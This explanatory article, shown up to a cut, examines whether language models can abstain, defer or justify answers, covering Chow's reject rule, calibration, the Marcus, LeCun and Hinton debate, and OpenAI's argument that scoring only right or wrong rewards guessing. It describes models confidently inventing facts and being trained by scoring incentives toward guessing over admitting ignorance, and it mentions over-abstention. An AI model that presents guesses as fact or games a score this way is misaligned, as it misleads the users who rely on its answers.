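# Whether language models can learn to abstain, defer or justify their outputs

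## What do abstaining, deferring and justifying mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue any text a user supplies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They can reply fluently to almost any question, including questions they cannot answer correctly, and a wrong reply usually reads just like a right one. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call the statement a *hallucination*, though some prefer *confabulation*.

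A language model *abstains* when it withholds an answer because the answer is likely to be wrong or because nobody could answer the question as it stands. It *defers* when it passes the question or decision to a person, a tool such as a search engine, or another model. It *justifies* an answer when it gives reasons or evidence that someone else can check. Critics argue that language models have no dependable way to do any of this because they work by continuing text.

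### From next token to answer

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

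Suppose the text so far ends with "her birthday is". Most of the probability will go to names of months, because such sentences nearly always continue that way. One month will dominate if the training text gave this woman's birthday many times. If it never did, the probability spreads over all twelve, and the software still picks one. No step checks whether the finished sentence is true. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, so a model produces it only when those tokens are probable.

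The probabilities come first from *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next word across huge amounts of text and a training program adjusts it towards the word that followed. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Developers then shape its behaviour in *post-training*. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) outlines the usual stages: fine-tuning on example replies so that the model follows instructions, optimisation against human feedback, and more recently training that rewards results a program can verify, such as a correct mathematical answer. Post-training makes rewarded behaviour more probable, so developers can encourage a model to abstain by rewarding it for doing so.

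### One question, four responses

The birthday of a little-known person makes a good test question because it has exactly one right answer and few documents record it. Researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their co-authors, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. These were confident guesses, and a blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. The disagreement among the dates was a sign of missing knowledge, but a user who asks only once can't see that disagreement.

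The model could instead have replied "I don't know", which is abstaining. The user learns nothing about Kalai but is not misled either.

The model could also have deferred, by running a web search or asking the user for more information. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants them to fill gaps from context or trusted outside sources first, and to question the user only if uncertainty remains. In one example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, and the approved reply explains that the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. OpenAI marks two other replies as violations, a flat "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill looks like ibuprofen. Asking also has drawbacks, though. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI would rather the model assume Rochester, New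 York, and state the assumption than ask which Rochester the user means.

The remaining response, which gives a date with its source, is an attempt to justify. In another OpenAI example, the assistant is asked for the population of Paraguay. It searches the web and reports about 6.97 million as of January 2025, citing a website's elaboration of United Nations data. The disapproved reply gives 6.11 million and also names a source, the 2022 census, but OpenAI faults it because the model's knowledge is probably out of date. Naming a source is therefore a weak justification. The reader has to be able to follow the source and find the claim there, and the claim has to be current. A model can just as easily attach a source that does not contain the date.

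### Abstaining, refusing and hedging

The research literature uses "abstention" more broadly than the definition above. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as "the refusal to answer a query" and considers whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the question and response accord with human values. In their scheme, a system scores each of these three on a scale from 0 to 1. It abstains fully if any score is 0, answers fully if all are 1, and otherwise combines the scores using a rule the designer chooses.

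That definition takes in a model that declines to help with a crime. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, keep the two apart. A *safety refusal* declines a harmful request that the model may be perfectly able to carry out, whereas a model that abstains lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, have test questions that show the difference. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock has a perfectly good answer, and a model's confidence in that answer has no bearing on whether to give it. (Inside the models they studied, the kinds of declining have separate representations with a common component.)

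The wording of a reply does not always show whether a model is abstaining or refusing for safety reasons. In one OpenAI example, a user probes for confirmation of a chemical-weapon recipe. The approved reply is a safety refusal, but it reads like an abstention because it begins by denying awareness of any such application. OpenAI itself calls this a lie of omission.

Hedging differs from abstaining because it still gives the user an answer, as in "I think it's 10 September". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) starts from the linguist George Lakoff's 1973 work, which treated hedges as words that make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. OpenAI reserves "I don't know" for cases where the model has no leading guess and "I think" for cases where its leading guess may well be wrong. It also ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer,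 a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, whether a hedged answer is better than no answer depends on how likely it is to be right.

A language model's hedges are only a weak sign that its answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

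Researchers also define abstention differently. Wen and colleagues treat expressing uncertainty as a form of abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a direct answer, including caveats. Others accept only a fixed phrase such as "IDK", so abstention rates from different studies may not measure the same behaviour.

### Grounds for abstaining

The simplest reason for a model to abstain is that it doesn't know the answer. Other people know Kalai's birthday, for example, but the model has not retained it. A question may also omit information needed to answer it. Nobody can say when "John Smith" was born without knowing which John Smith is meant. Kirichenko and colleagues give a case with more at stake, in which a dog owner with a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. A question can also rest on a false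 premise, as when someone asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize. Some questions have no known answer however they are worded, such as the day of Homer's birth, which no record gives. Kirichenko and colleagues also include questions whose answers may have changed since training and questions that depend on personal opinion, and they warn that the categories overlap.

The most useful reply depends on the grounds for not answering. A search may well find Kalai's birthday, but only the owner can supply the dog's weight, and the Einstein question needs a correction. Models often don't search, ask or correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 471 replies attempted an answer to a question that left out necessary context. Only 27 of them (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the gap before answering, and 52.0% of the 471 were wrong.

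### Chow's rule

The problem of when a machine should decline to answer is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and worked out how errors and rejections trade off under that rule. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, put the rule in a simple form for question answering. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer costs τ, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

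p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering pays only when p exceeds τ.

If τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. With p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.105 − 0.255 = −0.15, so the model should abstain even though its answer is more likely right than wrong. With p = 0.9, the expected score is 0.135 − 0.085 = +0.05, so the model should answer. A blind guess at a birthday, with p of about 0.003, has an expected score of about −0.85.

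Chow's own version assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty c to a rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates this as rejecting whenever the most probable answer has a probability of 1 − c or less, which is the same rule with c = 1 − τ. Recent proposals for testing language models instead award 1 point for a right answer and deduct τ/(1 − τ) for a wrong one. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this scoring also gives Chow's rule. At τ = 0.85, the penalty is about 5.7, so one error cancels the gain from more than five right answers.

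Whoever bears the consequences of a mistake, rather than the model, has to set the threshold. A low threshold is fine for a pub quiz, but the dose for the dog needs a high one. Estimating the probability p is harder. Terven and colleagues caution that the scoring gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it has an accurate estimate of its own chance of success. However, the rule does not require an exact value of p. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, it is enough to know that p is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

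In theory, the rule covers every reason to abstain, because any definite answer to an unanswerable question has a p of zero. But Wen and colleagues find that answerability is hard to capture through a model's confidence. For example, a model may be very sure of the arithmetic in a dosage calculation even though it invented the patient's weight.

### Coverage, selective risk and confidence

Two figures describe how a system that can abstain performs. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers. *Selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Imagine a model that would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, run under four policies and scored at τ = 0.85:

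| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% | −15 |
| Answer when fairly sure | 51 | 9 | 60% | 15% | 0 |
| Answer only when very sure | 38 | 2 | 40% | 5% | +4 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

The model in the last row is never wrong, but it is useless. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions the system answered. The model in the second row scores no better than it would by answering no questions, because its accuracy on the questions it answers is 85%, which only equals the threshold.

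The score also doesn't show *over-abstention*, which is declining questions the model would have answered correctly. In the third row, the model declines 60 questions and would have answered 32 of them correctly. Wen and colleagues list a looser measure that counts every abstention on a question the model should have answered, even if its answer would have been wrong.

The policies open to a model depend on its *confidence*, a number for how likely an answer is to be right, which is either read from the model or written in its output. A model has good *calibration* when its confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, and it can be good even when confidence doesn't help pick out the wrong ones. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The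 usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model can be well calibrated without discriminating well between right and wrong answers, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the model above attaches 70% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, and at τ = 0.85 it abstains every time. Now suppose it attaches 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, but at τ = 0.85 it answers everything, including all 30 errors. An engineer with a set of checked answers can fix this by rescaling the confidence scores, much as Terven and colleagues did with 500 question-and-answer pairs. Rescaling cannot help the first model because its confidence is the same for every answer. In real models, weak discrimination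 measurably reduces coverage.

Hedging does badly by this standard. *Wrong with Confidence* found that hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Discarding every hedged answer would still have left three-quarters of the errors.

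## What do Marcus, LeCun and Hinton say about it?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has criticised neural networks since the 1990s. Yann LeCun, who received a Turing Award in 2018, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, helped develop these networks. Marcus and LeCun both think the way a language model produces text makes it unreliable, though they identify different faults. Hinton thinks that models understand what they read and that their false statements resemble ordinary errors of human memory.

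### Marcus: one process for true and false statements

In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that a model produces true and false outputs by the same process, reconstructing which words are likely in a context. He writes that models don't distinguish truth from falsehood and never check their facts. He thinks perfect training data would not prevent false outputs, because the process that lets a model form new sentences also forms false ones.

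In his May 2025 essay *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus uses an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer as his example. The biography was right that Shearer played the bassist in *This Is Spinal Tap*, but it gave the character's name as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls and described Shearer, who is from Los Angeles, as British. Marcus suggests that the model filled in "British" because the word often appears near words such as "actor" and "comedian", much as players fill in blanks in the word game Mad Libs. Checking Shearer's Wikipedia page would have caught most of the errors in seconds.

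There are two claims here. The first is about how models generate text, and it is correct, because the same token-picking loop produces both true and false sentences. The second is about what a model can learn. It holds that nothing inside the model differs between the two cases, which doesn't follow from the first claim. A weather forecaster who uses one method for every forecast can still give rain a 90% chance on one day and 55% on another, and be right about how often each kind of day turns out wet. A language model could likewise give "Derek Smalls" a high probability and "David Stanhill" a low one, but only measurement can show whether it does.

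The charge that models never check facts is true of a single run through the text, but a developer can run the model again on its own answer or supply it with search results. Marcus's wording in May 2025 allows for this, since he says that models cannot *reliably* check their output against Wikipedia and "on their own may never be able to". He cites a test of 60 questions in which models were given the relevant CNN articles and still hallucinated at rates from 15% to 60%. That is good evidence that models of early 2025 strayed from their sources. But these models all predict tokens, so the fourfold difference in their rates also suggests that training and design affect hallucination a good deal.

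An experiment Marcus ran in 1998 bears more directly on learning to abstain. He told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that he trained small networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so no training example had a final 1. Marcus concludes that neural networks do well near their training examples and badly far from them. If so, a model trained to abstain on one kind of question may not abstain on another. But a network with one hidden layer is a poor guide to current systems, so this prediction needs to be tested on them.

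Marcus has kept to this position. In February 2025, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) argued that scaling alone had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. *A.I.’s Mirage Reasoning* (Simanaitis, 2026) relays his March 2026 criticism of how models handle images. In November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) repeated that language models lack reliability, while granting that "there is an argument that things are improving". Its evidence is mostly about investment returns, which have little bearing on whether a model can recognise its own errors. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, 2026) makes the more relevant point that tools may be hallucinating less, but their remaining errors still come in polished, confident language.

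Marcus wants systems in which facts are "first-class citizens", stored as records that a program can look up. He would combine neural networks with older, rule-based AI.

### LeCun: errors that multiply with length

LeCun's best-known argument concerns the length of an answer. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

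P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

If e = 0.001, or one fatal token in a thousand, a 100-token answer is right about 90% of the time. That falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, at 1,000 tokens and to about 1 in 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. Better training can reduce e, but getting 1,000-token answers right 99% of the time would require an e of about 0.00001, and longer answers would require a smaller e still.

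The formula does little to explain the invented birthdays, though. A date takes only a few tokens, so at e = 0.001 it would be right more than 99% of the time. A chatbot got Kalai's birthday wrong because it lacked the fact, and a blind guess gets the month alone wrong about 11 times in 12. "I don't know" is also a few tokens, and if it counts as an acceptable reply, the tree of correct answers includes it. So LeCun's argument doesn't rule out abstaining. It applies mainly to long answers and to work with many steps.

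LeCun called the formula's assumption that errors are independent a strong one in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Fridman asked in reply whether a model might correct itself. When LeCun showed the formula again in New York in September 2025, the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", the trade publication PPC Land reported.

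In fact the argument can do without independence. Let eₜ be the chance that token t is the first fatal error, given that everything before it is right. Then

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

holds exactly, whether or not errors are independent. What produces exponential decay is a risk of first error that stays above some fixed level as the answer grows.

This risk can be much lower than the average error rate. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each, of which 98 contain no errors and two contain 50 errors each. That is 100 errors in 100,000 tokens, an average of 0.001 per token. Because the errors are clustered, 98% of the answers are right, instead of the 37% expected if each token had an independent 0.001 chance of error.

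Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that e is the same for every token. They distinguish *key tokens*, such as those that state a fact or change the topic, from tokens that grammar and the preceding text largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key, their model is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_non is the much smaller error rate of the other tokens.

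Concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't help by itself. Take a 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens, each wrong with probability 1/90, and no errors elsewhere. The average error rate is again 0.001 and the answer is again right about 37% of the time. The difference appears only in longer answers, and it depends on how quickly the number of key tokens grows. For an answer of 10,000 tokens with the same error rate per key token:

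| Growth in key tokens | Number of key tokens | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.004% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 4% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 26% |
| None | 90 | 37% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. One of their main pieces of evidence is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But if that share is constant, key tokens grow in proportion to length, which is the case in the first row, where LeCun is right. They also cite a system that discards 99% of its stored context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. That result concerns how much earlier text a model needs, not how many chances to err an answer contains. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

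### Can a model recover from an error?

The formula also treats every error as permanent. Suppose instead that each token has a 0.001 chance of making a correct answer wrong and a 0.01 chance of correcting a wrong one. As the answer gets longer, the chance that it ends up correct levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but argues that his formula misdescribes real systems if a model with recoverable errors fits the data better.

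Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what counts as the answer. A false date in a finished biography stays false whatever follows it, but a model can make a slip in a calculation, correct it two lines later and still reach the right result. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. A commenter on the post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* takes the opposite view, calling LeCun empirically wrong because "inner monologue works". Inner monologue is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, usually called a *chain of thought*.

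To correct an error, a model needs some sign that it has made one. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives slight evidence that such signs exist. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so the other digits of the answer should make no difference. For example, 437 × 286 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42. Yet the two models tested were more accurate and more confident about the last digit when the digits before it were right than when they were wrong. Something in the models therefore differed between the two cases, even though they could not produce the whole answer correctly.

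The same result shows one error making the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this, in which the risk of error at step t is

qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹,

where q is the risk when everything so far is right and c is the effect of earlier errors. With q and c both at 0.001, the risk at step 1,000 is 2.7 times the risk at step 1. But the chance of an answer with no errors at all is still (1 − q)ⁿ, because until the first error there is nothing to carry forward. Snowballing makes faulty answers worse and recovery harder. The paper does not fit q or c to data, so it can't tell us how strong the effect is.

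The strongest evidence against the formula is what models can now do. In 2024 LeCun's slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are "not good for". By October 2026 he was telling an audience in Seoul that next-word prediction does very well in coding and mathematics, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). A program or a proof can run to thousands of tokens, and one bad step can ruin it. Models could not do well at such work if each token had around a 0.001 chance of introducing an error that was never corrected. However, some of the correction comes from outside the model, because a program can run tests on code or check a formal proof. Success in these fields is therefore weaker evidence that a model can catch its own errors in a biography.

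### Fixed computation and world models

LeCun also complains in his slides that a language model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. Each token passes through the same layers of the network, whether the question is about the capital of France or a hard integral. If a model has to begin its answer at once, it has no extra time to work out whether it knows the answer.

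The limit on computation applies to each token, so a model can do more computation by writing more tokens. With a chain of thought of 2,000 tokens, it performs roughly 2,000 times as much computation before its answer as it would for one token. But under LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ argument, each extra token is another chance to fail. If his formula held with a constant e, long reasoning would usually make answers worse. So if long reasoning improves them, either most errors in it are harmless or the model corrects them.

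Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes LeCun in May 2025 saying that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called it potentially dangerous that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. His company, AMI Labs, is building *world models*, which predict how a situation will change after a given action. His objection to today's agents matters more for deferring than for abstaining, because an agent that can't foresee what deleting a folder will do has no good basis for deciding whether to ask its owner first.

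### Hinton: people confabulate too

TeamDay's *Confabulation* explains that Hinton prefers the word "confabulation" because it comes from the psychology of memory, where it describes something people do all the time. His usual example is John Dean, a lawyer to President Nixon who testified under oath in 1973 about White House meetings, not knowing that they had been taped. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the recordings and found that Dean got much of the detail wrong but was right that there had been a cover-up. Hinton thinks Dean was trying to tell the truth and that his memory built plausible scenes out of what he knew.

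Hinton also holds that models understand language. In October 2025 he told the comedian Jon Stewart that AI search now understands a question "in pretty much the same way people do" (The Singju Post, 2025). In *Living with Alien Beings*, he calls it a "crazy idea" that language models are just stochastic parrots, programs that string likely words together without regard to meaning. One of his examples, according to a summary by Stellar Moments, is a pair of sentences from the linguist Noam Chomsky, "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please". John is the one being pleased in the first sentence and the one doing the pleasing in the second. Chomsky had claimed that language models could not tell the two apart, but Hinton says chatbots handle them perfectly.

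In a talk in Toronto, Hinton gave Marcus as an example of "a person doing confabulation". He described Marcus as saying that neural networks merely patch together text from the web. Hinton said the networks store no text, only *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of their connections, so Marcus was making up a story about how they work.

In his reply, *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus says he meant "pastiche" only as an analogy. He adds that weights can reproduce text closely, citing about a hundred examples from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI in which ChatGPT continued articles almost word for word. Marcus and Hinton disagree less on this point than they seem to, because a network that stores only weights can still recover some passages from them.

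Marcus's stronger reply is that similar errors can have quite different causes. ChatGPT once stated that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He doesn't, though Gary Oswalt did illustrate a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus says he has never met a person who made up such a claim except as a joke.

Dean is an odd example to set against worries about abstaining. He was as sure of his false details as of his true ones, and if models resemble him, their confidence will be of little use for deciding which answers to withhold. Dean was also recalling meetings he had attended. If someone had asked him for a stranger's birthday, he would presumably have said he didn't know it, which a chatbot failed to do when asked for Kalai's. Hinton's comparison explains how a well-meaning speaker can say false things, but it doesn't show whether a model can notice that it is doing so.

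### Doubt about wording and doubt about fact

A more technical argument is that a model's next-token probabilities don't show why it is unsure. It may not know the fact, or it may know the fact but have several ways to put it.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it assigns a probability of one third each to starting its reply with "Paris", "The capital" and "It's". All three lead to the same answer. If someone instead asks for the month of Kalai's birthday, the model might assign one third each to "March", "June" and "October". *Entropy*, the standard measure of how widely probability is spread, is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in both cases, even though the model should answer the first question and abstain on the second.

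In symbols, the probability of a first word w adds up contributions from every meaning m that the full answer could have:

P(w) = Σₘ P(m) P(w | m).

The decision to abstain depends on P(m), the probability of a meaning, which can't be determined from P(w) alone. In principle, P(m) can be calculated by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that share that meaning. In practice, researchers sample several complete answers and group them by meaning, a method known as semantic entropy. The argument therefore rules out inferring what a model knows from the probability of one token, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

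Grouping answers by meaning doesn't remove every difficulty. If someone asks for any French city, the probability will spread over Lyon, Nice and Marseille, all correct. A model may also assign nearly all the probability to a falsehood that its training text often repeats, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and agreement among its answers can't correct that mistake.

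### Are models indifferent to truth?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "hallucination" and "confabulation" are both the wrong words. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. A liar tracks the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. *Soft* bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for truth. *Hard* bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. They hold that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, even when it happens to be true. Whether it is hard bullshit depends on whether a chatbot can have anything like an intention. Marcus, who denies that models have intentions or egos, could accept only that the output is soft bullshit.

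In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, Hilarius Bookbinder replies that models do contain facts about the world and that their output is too systematic to be random bullshit. On this account, a model's errors fill gaps between things it has learned, as people with severe amnesia fill gaps in their memories.

The charge that language models are indifferent to truth fits some kinds of training better than others. Pretraining takes no account of truth, though it favors true statements when they are also the common ones. Training on answers that a program can verify does reward correctness. Training on human approval falls somewhere between, since people can approve of a persuasive mistake. These differences don't settle whether a model *cares* about truth, and perhaps nothing would. But a system that cares about nothing could still answer 99% of questions correctly and abstain on the other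 1%, which is what a user needs from it.

### What the arguments predict

Several of these claims are precise enough to test:

- If a model has no internal trace of the difference between truth and falsehood, as Marcus says, then no measurement of its probabilities or internal activity should rank right answers above wrong ones on new questions. AUROC should stay near 0.5.
- If models cannot check their own work, a second look without outside help should reject right answers about as often as wrong ones.
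- If Marcus's experiment with even numbers carries over to large models, training a model to abstain should work on questions like those in the training set and fail on unfamiliar kinds.
- If LeCun's formula holds, the logarithm of accuracy should fall in a straight line as answers to equally hard questions get longer, and longer chains of thought should do more harm than good.
- If models confabulate as Dean did, they should get the gist right more often than the details, and be about as confident in their false details as in their true ones.
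- If doubt about wording is what hides doubt about fact, confidence scores that group answers by meaning should pick out errors better than scores from single tokens.
- If training leaves a model indifferent to truth, a model that learns to say "I don't know" should say it as often on questions it would have answered correctly as on those it would have got wrong.

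## Why do language models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang offer a two-part explanation in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Pretraining leads models to produce false statements even if the training text contains none. Developers then fail to remove them all, because the tests they use to compare models reward guessing over saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

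### Generating statements and judging them

A model could avoid all errors by copying true documents word for word, or by answering "I don't know" to everything. But pretraining rewards a model for matching the whole range of text that people write, including text it has not seen, and both models would match it poorly. The proof shows that a model that matches the text can make few errors only if it can also tell valid statements from false ones.

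Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number in each. The training text contains only valid statements. Now set a quiz in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are random picks from E. To use a language model as the judge, look up the probability it gives each statement and label the statement valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|. Let err_quiz be the share of the quiz that the model mislabels, and err the probability that it generates an error when it writes. Then

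err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures how badly the model's output matches the source text. It is the gap between the share of the output above the threshold and the share of the source text above it.

The judge can err by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a true one. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates an accepted one with probability above 1/|E|, so accepting it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. The judge rejects a true statement when the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the model must put about as much total probability below the threshold as the source text does. True statements below the threshold each receive at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

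Suppose the text mentions 1,000 people equally often and always gives their birthdays. Each person has one right date, 364 wrong ones and one valid abstention ("I don't know her birthday"), so |V| is 2,000 and |E| is 364,000. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. Each birthday it has learned gets a probability of 1/1,000, well above the threshold of 1/364,000. Each of the others gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the judge wrongly rejects all 200 correct dates, which make up 10% of the quiz. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.5%, or 19.5%. The actual error rate, counted directly, is 19.9%.

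Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to outputs above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would improve its fit to the text, and training makes such adjustments. The proof doesn't depend on the model writing one token at a time, so it doesn't support Marcus and LeCun's view that the way a model produces text is at fault. Any system that imitates a body of text closely enough would have the same problem.

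### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know one only if the date appeared in its training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often unseen cases will turn up, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If one birthday statement is removed from the training text at random, the remaining text lacks that person's birthday only if no other statement gave it. The chance that a new statement concerns an unseen birthday is therefore about the same as the share of training statements that are the only record of a birthday. If 20 million of 100 million statements are the only record, perhaps from obituaries, that chance is about 20%.

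For an unseen birthday, a model can do no better than one chance in 365. If it also states dates as often as the text does, it will get about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of statements that appear once. With N at 100 million and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18%. At one million statements it falls to about 8%, so the result is strong only for large collections of facts. They also describe a learning method whose error rate is close to s, which means that nobody can raise the bound by much.

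Facts that appear only once in the training text matter to the bound because they indicate how many other facts the text never mentions. The bound does not depend on models forgetting facts they have seen once, since the method that comes close to it memorises every fact in the text. A real model may also fail to retain some of the facts it saw once, which would add to its errors.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem holds even when the text includes it. A model that imitates the text will abstain as often as the writers did, and the writers abstained when they themselves didn't know the answer. Obituary writers, for example, usually know the date of birth, so a model that imitates them will usually give a date even if it hasn't learned the correct one.

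Other errors have different causes. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counted correctly by spelling the word out. Invented references are harder for the theory to explain. Most publications appear many times in training text, in reference lists and on authors' web pages, yet models have been notorious for making references up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database, which is plausible, but the once-seen bound doesn't predict it.

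### An exam that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where pretraining left it guessing. Whether developers want that depends partly on how they score models. On an exam of 100 questions, a model might have a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions, a 60% chance on each of 20 and a 5% chance on each of the last 20. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. In the last three columns, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which gives Chow's rule with a threshold of t.

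| Policy | Right | Wrong | Right-or-wrong score | t = 0.5 (error costs 1) | t = 0.75 (error costs 3) | t = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 | −200 |
| Skip the 20 hardest | 69 | 11 | 69 | 58 | 36 | −30 |
| Answer only the 60 easiest | 57 | 3 | 57 | 54 | 48 | 30 |

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model scores best by answering every question, however unlikely it is to be right, because a guess can add points but never lose them. The incentive to guess is strongest where the model has partial knowledge. Answering the 20 hardest questions adds one point and 19 errors, while answering the 20 of middling difficulty adds 12 points. Blind guesses add almost nothing. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) simulated 10,000 birthday questions for two programs that each knew 3,000 of the answers,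 and the one that guessed the rest scored 3,023.

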